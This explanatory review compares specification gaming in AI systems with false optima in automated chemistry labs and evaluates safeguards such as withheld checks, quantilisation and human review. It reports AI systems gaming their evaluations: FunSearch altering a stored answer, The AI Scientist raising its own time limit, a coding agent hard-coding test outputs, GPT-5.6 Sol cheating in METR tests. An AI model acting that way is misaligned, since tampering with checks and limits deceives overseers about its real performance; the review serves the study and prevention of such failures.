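Most documented cases of specification gaming come from video games, simulated robots and programming tasks. The mechanisms are the same in a laboratory, but games take fewer resources to run than experiments, and researchers can watch replays of them. These differences affect how often specification gaming happens and how soon anyone notices it.

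### Three collections of cases

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020), the earliest of the main collections, gathers stories from researchers in evolutionary computation and artificial life. Most of these stories had circulated only by word of mouth. The 2020 essay by Krakovna and colleagues covers AI more widely and draws on a list of about 60 examples, compiled from older lists and contributions from other researchers.

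*AI Finds A Way*, the August 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues, is more carefully sourced. Sixteen of its 26 accounts are new and come from the scientists involved, and the other ten come from interviews, papers and blog posts. The editors issued an open call and approached people directly, including some who had told them a story at a conference. They left out most tests that researchers had staged to provoke bad behaviour.

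A first-hand account is better evidence than a rumour but weaker than a repeated experiment. The call also asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, especially in ways that might be unsafe. These collections therefore leave out runs that went as expected and cannot be used to estimate how often gaming happens. They probably under-represent laboratories too, because a yield that was 8 points too high makes a less interesting story than a boat that drives in circles.

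### Three classic examples and their laboratory counterparts

In the best-known case of a fooled sensor, from 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by showing a person pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's single viewpoint. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. A by-product can go unnoticed under the product peak for a similar reason. The chromatograph merges everything that leaves the column at the same moment, just as a single camera merges everything along its line of sight.

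OpenAI researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. The score left something out, as does the score for the hypothetical flow reactor described earlier, which is highest when the reactor wastes most of its starting material.

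A 2018 experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber is the closest match to a laboratory case in which the test environment is flawed. They trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a player inside the imitation. In some runs, the player found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from ever firing. The strategy would fail in the real game because it worked only where the imitation was wrong. A recipe or controller tuned in a digital twin could plausibly fail on real equipment for the same reason.

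Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying fault in simulator-bug examples is a wrong assumption about how the environment works. People make such assumptions about real equipment too, so these examples are relevant to real laboratories even though those have no simulator bugs.

### Cases on physical equipment

The software acted on physical equipment in only two of the 26 accounts in the 2026 collection. One is the evolved radio, and the other involves a tokamak in Lausanne, a fusion research machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a very hot ionised gas. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control the tokamak's magnetic coils. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had not thought possible.

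But the network had used coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, said in a 2023 podcast interview that the physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again because they were afraid something would break. The team took those coils out of the network's control and retrained it. The new version controlled the plasma without straining the machine.

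The plasma in this real tokamak was stable, but the objective left out a precaution that every engineer there took for granted. The evidence is one participant's recollection, with no measurement of the strain and no report of damage. The software steered a single experiment and did not choose the next one, so the tokamak was not an autonomous laboratory in the usual sense. Even so, it is the closest example in the classic collections to the unsafe optimum a chemist would worry about.

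Another scientific case, this one in simulation, shows why surprising results shouldn't all be rejected. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn had a program assemble virtual optics experiments to produce entangled photons, whose properties are linked. He gave it two light sources, each able to produce pairs with three linked states, and assumed that it could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. The program reached ten. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Krenn worked out that it had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s, which produced the extra dimension by making it impossible to tell which source the photons came from.

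A yield above 100% is certainly an error, but Krenn's upper limit of nine was only his own estimate, and a filter that discarded every result above it would have deleted the discovery.

A language model that writes code can game a task by tampering with the test or its limits. FunSearch is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch had found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make the task easier. In another project, The AI Scientist, an agent that ran out of time raised its own limit from two hours to four. Novikov suspects that systems that write and run code are more prone to this than searches over a more restricted set of options.

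### What changes in a laboratory

The small number of trials in laboratory campaigns probably makes gaming rarer, because the optimiser has fewer chances to come across a flaw it can exploit. The campaigns described earlier took between 11 and about 100 experiments, whereas a program learning a video game may take millions of steps.

However, prior knowledge can partly make up for a lack of trials. One task in the dungeon game NetHack is to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained a program on this task with rewards based on a language model's judgements of progress, and it recorded a 40% success rate without leaving the first level. The program ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which made monsters change appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle, and the scoring code counted this as reaching the Oracle. Earlier programs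 had not found this trick, and the researchers suspect that the language model's guidance made rare situations easier to reach. An agent that knows chemistry could plausibly reach a rare artefact in fewer runs than a statistical method would.

Physical flaws are harder to notice than software flaws. Researchers training agents to fight battles in StarCraft II saw the rewards rise and thought training was going well, until they watched the agents play and saw them leaving the permitted area, which handed control to the game's built-in player. A chemist looking at a false optimum, however, sees an ordinary chromatogram with a large peak in the right place. Physical flaws may also be harder to fix. Changing one threshold stopped a Pokémon-playing program from collecting rewards for watching animated flowers, but separating two overlapping compounds may require a new column and a new method.

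Instrument drift can make specification gaming either less likely or harder to detect. Lamps age and columns wear out, so an artefact that depends on a delicate condition may disappear before the optimiser can settle on it. But drift also gives chemists an innocent explanation when a result does not repeat, and it can look like progress. If a detector's response rises by 1% a day, a reaction with a true yield of 70% will measure about 77% after ten days, so later recipes appear better than earlier ones.

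The most important difference is how long it takes to learn the true result. A hidden software test can run within minutes of the visible one. In a laboratory, isolating a product may take days and testing a battery may require months of cycling. The correction to the A-Lab paper took more than two years. In the meantime, the optimiser may use its remaining experiments to search around a false optimum, and other researchers may build on the result.

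Specification gaming is therefore likely to be rarer and easier to miss in laboratories than in software. Either factor would result in few published cases, so the number of cases alone cannot show which matters more.

### How large are the rates in software?

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured gaming by agents that write large programs. Each of the 30 tasks came with a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent could see the first set, which checked features one at a time. The second set stayed hidden and checked the same features in combination, as the specification required. The measure of gaming was

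gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the gap varied widely. At the 90th percentile (only a tenth of runs had a larger gap), the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

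The most striking case involved a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. One agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up on request. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the table, a false optimum, because it scored higher on the visible tests.

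Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. This is specification gaming if the definition does not require intent, but a reader could reasonably call it unfinished work. More search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores. Showing the agents more tests cut the gap from 35 points to 9 for the database task but raised it by 25 points for the compiler.

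Stronger models had smaller gaps in this study, which suggests that skill reduces failures from unfinished work, but it may not reduce cheating. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software (METR, 2026). OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though the finding is unfavourable to the company.

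METR was trying to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). Figures in R&D World show that the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

| How a cheating run counts | Estimated time horizon |
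|---|---|
| As a failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| As a success | Over 270 hours |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating runs also removes data on some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The A-Lab's count of successes also depended on what counted as making a material.

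None of these rates can be applied to laboratories. An agent that writes code can often read the tests, store the answers or change the scoring program, but a Bayesian optimiser that sets temperatures and flow rates has no equivalent options. A 25,000-line program also has thousands of internal connections that the visible tests miss, while a typical reaction campaign has a few settings and one or two instruments. A laboratory's rate of false results would depend on its detectors and chemistry, which no programming test measures. The method of comparing a visible score with a hidden reference does carry over to laboratories, and OPERA used it.

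### Can anyone game nature?

A chemist might argue that laboratory cases differ from the classic examples because software cannot corrupt a physical measurement. A programming mistake can let a simulated ramp pass through a wall, but it cannot make a real film conduct electricity. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives good grounds for this view. If a model expects a film to conduct well and the instrument shows that it doesn't, the search discards the film. The reading does not depend on the model's confidence, its training data or how persuasively it writes. Software-only research systems seldom have such a check. Of the nine systems in the survey that ran a full research loop by themselves, only CAMEO, a materials-science system older than language-model agents, had an externally validated check inside the loop.

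This is a strong argument that laboratories are harder to game than systems that grade their own work, but it does not show that they cannot be gamed. Nature determines what is in the flask, but the optimiser receives a number that a detector and a script have produced from it. The evolved radio gamed its objective without breaking any law of physics. Ding and colleagues accept this limit, noting that a laboratory can misidentify a crystal if none of its instruments responds to the feature that distinguishes it, and that nothing in the loop would reveal the mistake. They add that a language-model agent can run a correct protocol, obtain a real measurement and still attach an unsupported explanation to it.

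Researchers can eventually check whether an experiment really improved by isolating the product or repeating the synthesis elsewhere. Dharna and colleagues think science can make good use of surprising results because of replication and expert scrutiny, though they also count the laboratory among the things an optimiser may learn to exploit. But these checks usually come after the campaign, when the optimiser has already chosen all its experiments.

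### Is it gaming if the software only follows its readings?

Another objection is that a statistical optimiser cannot game anything. A Gaussian process fits curves to numbers, and a formula picks the next experiment. Neither represents the detector or looks for loopholes, and both would work the same way if every reading were accurate. On this view, the problem is only a measurement error, which analytical chemists have long known how to find and correct. Calling it gaming blames the software for a bad measurement and may distract people from fixing it.

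The description of the optimiser is right, but it also fits many of the classic examples. The program steering the boat had no concept of a race. Some of these examples do not involve an agent that takes actions. CycleGAN, an image-translation method, had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then rebuild the photographs from the maps. The network was reducing an error score, as a curve-fitting program does, and it encoded the missing detail in each map as a pattern too faint for people to see.

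The term "gaming" is useful because it describes how selection can turn a rare error into a common outcome. In the earlier numerical example, only 1% of conditions had an artefact, but nearly all the longest searches ended on one of those conditions.

An optimiser can also find a new exploit after researchers fix the first. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiding team first won by carrying a wall away across an endless plain. The researchers enclosed the playing area, but the hiders later learned to push the other team's ramps out through the enclosing walls. Similarly, if chemists removed one measurement artefact, a Bayesian optimiser would move on to the next-highest reading, whether it was genuine or another artefact.

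Chemists could test which description fits a particular campaign by using a more reliable method to check a sample of the runs the optimiser favoured and a sample of runs under randomly chosen conditions. If inflated readings were equally common in both, "measurement error" would be an adequate name. If they were much more common among the favoured runs, the search would have been selecting for the error.

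## Which safeguards catch or prevent a false optimum?

An optimiser cannot identify a false optimum from its own readings alone, however it analyses them. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a general version of this for a program that learns from possibly distorted rewards between 0 and 1. For every world that fits the program's observations, another fits them equally well but has the true rewards reversed, so a state with a true reward of 0.9 in one has a true reward of 0.1 in the other. Different distortions make the observed rewards identical. The program therefore makes the same choices in both worlds, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other.

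The proof allows for any distortion, but chemists can rule out particular errors with extra measurements. Which errors they can rule out depends on whether they check the instrument signal, the processed number, the chosen quantity or the goal.

### Checking the signal

| Check | What the chemists do | Fault it catches | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Run the recipe without the starting material, or inject plain solvent | A reagent that produces a signal where the product should be, or carry-over from the last sample | A by-product that forms only from the starting material |
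| Internal standard | Add a known amount of another compound and divide by its peak | Uneven injection | A by-product under the product's peak |
| Calibration check | Measure a sample of known content during the campaign | Drift or a saturated detector | Interference that the known sample does not contain |
| Randomised run order | Repeat earlier recipes at random times | Drift that makes later recipes look better | An error that the recipe itself causes |

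Chemists should run blanks under the conditions the optimiser favours, because an artefact usually depends on the recipe. A blank run at room temperature won't reveal interference that occurs only at 100 °C.

Adding a known amount of pure product to a finished sample is a stronger calibration check because the detector measures it alongside all the other ingredients. If the addition should raise the reading by 20 points but raises it by 30, something in the mixture is amplifying the signal. In the GPT-5 protein campaign, this check could have tested whether an ingredient made the fluorescent protein brighter. It would not reveal a by-product whose signal overlaps the product's peak, because the by-product contributes the same amount to the reading before and after the addition.

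A Bayesian optimiser chooses each run from earlier results, so chemists cannot randomise the order of the whole campaign. Instead, they can repeat a reference recipe at random times and, at the end, rerun the best recipes alongside older ones. One check for every ten runs adds 10% to the number of runs.

Most of the evidence for these checks comes from routine analysis, not from trials against an optimiser, but automated equipment clearly needs them. When Schenk and colleagues repeated prints, parts made one after another generally varied more than parts made at the same time, probably because conditions changed between prints. Christensen and colleagues set a photoreactor to 25 °C and found that it rose to 33 °C with the lamps on and fell to 10 °C with them off. A supplier then built them a reactor with cooling channels between the wells, and its temperature stayed between 24 and 26 °C.

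### Checking the processed number

A mass balance adds up the product, by-products and unreacted starting material, and the total should be close to 100%. In the earlier example of a by-product that absorbs three times as strongly as the product, condition B gave 50% product and 15% by-product but a measured yield of 95%. If the other 35% is unreacted starting material and the software measures it correctly, the total is 130%, which exposes an error that the 95% yield alone would not. If the 35% had instead turned into tar that leaves no peak, the total would be 95% and the check would miss the error. The main extra work is calibrating the detector for the starting material and any known by-products.

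A simple software check can catch yields above 100%, but its effect depends on how the software handles them. If it deletes the reading, the optimiser may settle on a nearby condition that falsely reads 97%. If it cuts the value to 100%, the false result gets a perfect score. It is better to pause the search in that region until a person has checked the reading. The limit must also be a physical one, because a limit based on expectations can exclude a real discovery, as Krenn's expected maximum of nine dimensions would have done.

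Inspecting raw data takes an expert's time, but it can reveal errors that a single score hides. In the A-Lab's diffraction patterns, poor fits revealed such errors. Leeman and colleagues recommend that researchers also try to disprove each identification. Before claiming a new compound of three elements, they should test whether simpler known compounds, leftover starting materials or contaminants explain the pattern equally well.

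### Checking the chosen quantity

Software can report the best available trade-offs between objectives, known as the Pareto front, instead of combining the objectives into one score. A recipe belongs on the front if no other recipe does better on one objective without doing worse on another. For the hypothetical flow reactor, a front for hourly output and unreacted material would include the 10-minute, 2-minute and 1-minute recipes. A chemist would see that the 1-minute recipe leaves 1.5 mmol of unreacted material for every mmol of product.

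Mapping a Pareto front usually takes more runs than finding a single optimum, and it does not reveal drawbacks that nobody measures. An artefact that inflates one objective can also put a bad recipe on the front, because the recipe with the highest reading on any one objective is always there. If the software calculates two objectives from the same peak, one artefact can inflate both.

### Checking the goal

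Isolating the product and weighing it comes closest to testing the goal directly. This is slow and uses more material, and the weight includes trapped solvent and impurities, so chemists also need a purity test. For new solid materials, Leeman and colleagues note that many chemical societies require an analysis of which elements are present and in what proportions. This analysis usually gives an average over the whole sample, so it can mislead when the sample is a mixture, as many of the A-Lab's powders were. The components of a mixed powder are also hard to separate.

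A larger-scale run tests whether the recipe tolerates slower heating, cooling and mixing, and repeating the work on other equipment tests whether the recipe depends on one machine. In earlier work by Schenk's group, results varied by up to 3% on the same printer and up to 11% between printers, so repeats on one machine would have badly underestimated the variation a user could expect. A laboratory at another site should also measure the product in a different way, because the same analytical method will show the same by-product under the same peak.

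### Confirming the ten best results

The numerical model of a random search shows how much a few independent measurements can help. Readings have a random error of 5 points, and an artefact adds 40 points to the reading at 1% of the conditions. After 1,000 runs, the best reading averages 97%, while the true yield under those conditions averages 54%.

The chemists now stop the search and re-measure the ten conditions with the highest readings. They use a method whose likely errors differ, such as NMR instead of chromatography. Suppose this method also has a random error of 5 points but is not affected by the artefact. If both methods were free of artefacts, the difference between their readings would have a standard deviation of

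√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points

The winner's gap is about 97 − 54 = 43 points, or roughly six standard deviations. The optimizer's curse accounts for about 11 of these points, because the shrinkage formula would lower the winner's expected true yield to about 86% even if there were no artefact. The remaining 32 points are almost five times the scatter expected around that estimate, so chance is a very poor explanation for them.

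On average, about eight of the ten conditions have artefacts. If the chemists reject any condition with a gap of more than 21 points, they will catch over 99% of those artefacts and wrongly reject about 2% of the valid results. The best condition that passes will typically have a true yield in the high sixties, close to the 69% that a search without artefacts achieves. In roughly one search in eight, all ten conditions have artefacts and the chemists have to continue down the list.

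Ten more measurements add only 1% to a search of 1,000 runs but 20% to a campaign of 50, where re-measuring the top three results might be more practical. Confirmation could take much longer if it involves isolating the product each time.

### Faults that both methods share

An independent detector does not help if the sample is wrong before it reaches either instrument. Let s be an error from sample preparation, and let b₁ and b₂ be the artefacts of the two methods:

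reading 1 = true yield + s + b₁ + random error

reading 2 = true yield + s + b₂ + random error

When chemists subtract one method's reading from the other's, any error the two methods share cancels out. In a plausible but undocumented case, a reaction with a true yield of 54% loses 44% of its solvent before the robot takes a sample. The concentration rises by a factor of 1/0.56, so both methods report a yield of about 96%. The difference between the readings is close to zero, and their agreement makes the false result more convincing.

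Adding an internal standard before the reaction would solve this problem, because evaporation would concentrate the standard and the product equally. Adding it to the whole mixture afterwards would also work, but adding it only to the sample the robot withdraws would not, because that sample is already too concentrated.

The Merck robot introduced an error even earlier, when it dispensed slurries inaccurately and the reactions did not contain the amounts in the log. Even correctly measured yields would have been recorded against the wrong recipe. Christensen and colleagues found the problem by repeating whole reactions. A thorough confirmation therefore starts with fresh stock solutions, preferably prepared by another person or machine.

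### Should the optimiser see the check?

In the model, measuring every run by both methods and giving the optimiser the average is much less safe than checking ten results at the end. Suppose the independent method also has artefacts, which add 40 points at a different 1% of the conditions. Each artefact now raises the average by only 20 points, but twice as many conditions have one. About four searches in five still select an artefact, and the laboratory has made 1,000 extra measurements instead of ten.

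If a check is part of the objective, the search also selects conditions where the check is wrong. Withholding the check from the search avoids this. In the confirmation procedure, the ten conditions were not selected for errors in the independent method, so the chance that the method is wrong about any of them is only about 10%.

If the software scores each run by the lower of the two readings, a condition must have an artefact in both methods to benefit much. If the artefacts are unrelated, only about one condition in 10,000 would have both. This is a good design for a laboratory that can take both measurements, but it leaves no measurement outside the score to reveal a fault they share.

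Checks that the optimiser can see can still help. In OPERA, agents were misled by the score far less often when they also saw the residuals. A laboratory with several checks can show the optimiser the cheap ones and withhold the most reliable. If it has only one reliable check, it should withhold that one.

Chemists can turn a withheld check into a target without meaning to if they restart a campaign whenever its winner fails the check. Suppose a false optimum has a 5% chance of passing. If every campaign ends on a false optimum and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one passes in ten campaigns is about 40%. After several restarts, the chemists need a different check for the final result.

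### Stopping early

AI alignment researchers have proposed ways to limit the damage from a flawed objective when nobody can correct it. The simplest is to stop optimising early. Karwowski and colleagues found that their stopping rule prevented the true reward from falling in every one of their simulated experiments. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to stop before any plausible true reward starts to fall, even if most are still rising. If the flawed reward is further from the true one than the user assumed, the rule may offer no protection.

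In the laboratory model, stopping after 30 conditions instead of 300 lowers the chance of ending on an artefact from 89% to 24% and raises the average true yield from 50% to 54%. Without artefacts, however, stopping at 30 would lower the average yield from 66% to 58%, and the chemists cannot tell from the readings alone whether artefacts are present.

An occasional expensive measurement can help a laboratory decide when to stop optimizing. Karwowski and colleagues note that one can use such a measurement to estimate how far the flawed reward is from the true one. For example, a laboratory could isolate the product of its best recipe every 25 runs and stop if the measured yield had risen substantially but the isolated yield had not.

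### Choosing at random among good options

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced another approach, quantilisation, developed there by Jessica Taylor. A quantiliser chooses at random from the top fraction, q, of a trusted set of options, instead of taking the option with the highest score. Taylor's example of the problem is a program that tries to win money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash.

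The table applies this to the 1,000 conditions in the model.

| Choice | Chance of an artefact | Average reading | Average true yield | True yield if there were no artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reading | over 99% | 97% | 54% | 69% |
| Random from top 1% | 77% | 82% | 49% | 64% |
| Random from top 5% | 19% | 67% | 56% | 58% |
| Random from top 10% | 10% | 62% | 55% | 56% |
| Random from top 50% | 2% | 50% | 47% | 47% |

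Choosing from the top 5% makes an artefact much less likely and reduces the average overstatement from 43 points to about 12. But it raises the true yield by only about 2 points, and would lower it by 11 if there were no artefacts. Confirming the ten best results works much better in this model. Quantilisation makes more sense when a false optimum would be dangerous and no independent measurement is available beforehand.

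Quantilisation is attractive mainly because it selects any option at most 1/q times as often as the trusted set does, where q is the top-scoring fraction it chooses from (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). If 1% of the trusted set has artefacts, choosing from the top 5% gives at most a 20% chance of selecting one (1% / 0.05). Performance is guaranteed only if there is a limit to how far the score can understate the true result. Otherwise, imitating the trusted examples is safer.

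Carey tested quantilisation on three simulated tasks: driving a car between two hills, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The trusted sets were hundreds or thousands of human demonstrations. Ordinary optimisers gamed all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better than them each time. But the quantilisers were clearly better than simple imitation of people only on the hopping task, and somewhat worse on the other two. The guarantee applied only to pinball, so the theory did not predict where the method would work best.

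*Embedded Agency* (2019) identifies two practical difficulties: finding a distribution to trust and deciding how much risk to accept. It cautions that a user can keep adjusting the risk level for apparently better performance until the method fails, possibly without warning. In the model, moving from the top 5% to the top 1% raises the average reading by 15 points but lowers the true yield by about 7. A laboratory also cannot use the runs of a Bayesian search as its trusted set, because the search may already have concentrated them around an artefact. It would need a list of conditions fixed in advance.

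*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes quantilisation as a complement to better oversight and groups the method with satisficing, which means taking the first option that exceeds a threshold. If a laboratory tests the model's conditions in random order and stops at the first reading above about 60%, it gets almost the same results as it would by choosing from the top 5%, but after about 20 runs instead of 1,000. Both methods rely on the intuition that finding an exploit takes more optimisation than finding the intended solution. This intuition is doubtful for an artefact that grows smoothly with temperature, since a Bayesian optimiser can find it within a few runs.

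### Treating the objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes that software should treat a stated objective as evidence about the goal, not as the goal itself. The software starts with a set of possible goals and updates the probability of each:

P(goal | objective) ∝ P(objective | goal, familiar conditions) × P(goal)

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that inverse reward design assumes people tend to choose objectives that work well in the conditions they have in mind. In other conditions, the goals that fit the evidence may give the same option different values, and the software avoids options whose value is uncertain.

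Suppose the chemists with the flow reactor chose hourly output as their objective while using residence times of 5 to 10 minutes. They might care only about output, or they might also count each mmol of unreacted material as a loss equal to half a mmol of product. The table shows each recipe's hourly value under both goals.

| Residence time | Value if only output matters | Value if waste also matters |
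|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60 | 59 |
| 5 minutes | 110 | 105 |
| 2 minutes | 190 | 134 |
| 1 minute | 236 | 54 |

Within the familiar range, 5 minutes is best for both goals, so the chemists' choice of objective is not evidence of which goal they have. An ordinary optimiser would choose 1 minute, but one that compares the worst case for each recipe would choose 2 minutes, which is worth at least 134.

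*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that software can also request input on cases where the goals conflict, and that inverse reward design reduced reward hacking in the original experiments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several objectives, each written for a different setting. A chemist could write one for screening and another for production, and the software would treat each as separate evidence.

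The method handles drawbacks left out of the objective better than it handles false readings, and someone still has to list waste as a possible concern. It would also lead to wrong conclusions if the chemists had copied their objective from an old project without checking that it worked. Its value in a real chemical campaign remains unproven.

### Human review

The best recent evidence on human review comes from mathematics. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, for three months. In AlphaEvolve, language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score on an evaluation function that the system cannot edit. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers on their findings.

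Bäuerle and colleagues describe reward hacking as a frequent failure but do not give a rate. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Another described a program that created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. Before each experiment, a separate AI critic looked for known ways of gaming the evaluation. It caught many common ones, but others emerged during the search.

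Participants seldom read the programs, which could exceed 1,000 lines. They looked at the mathematical objects the programs produced, pictures of those objects, and whether the score was rising by more than rounding error. They often ran a short experiment first, closed any loopholes they found, and started again. Some used extra metrics, such as the best score among solutions that broke no rules.

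This is good evidence that expert users can find exploits that an automated check misses. It does not show how many exploits the experts missed, and the researchers, who all work at Google DeepMind, acknowledge that they have limited evidence that their diagnostic tools work. The same approach would be harder for chemists, because a false peak may look just like a real one, whereas a mathematician can often check a proposed object exactly. The participants also had no strict limits on computing, but every restart in a laboratory uses up materials and instrument time.

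AI review is not yet an established substitute for other safeguards. Ding and colleagues cite an earlier chemistry project in which GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own system's work. Newer models may well do better, but no reviewer can recover information that the instrument did not record.

Outside reviewers also need the code, run records and raw data behind the final score. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Most of these systems do computational research. A chemistry laboratory would also need to release its raw chromatograms or spectra, including those from failed runs. Otherwise, reviewers may have to reconstruct the data from published plots, as the A-Lab's critics did.
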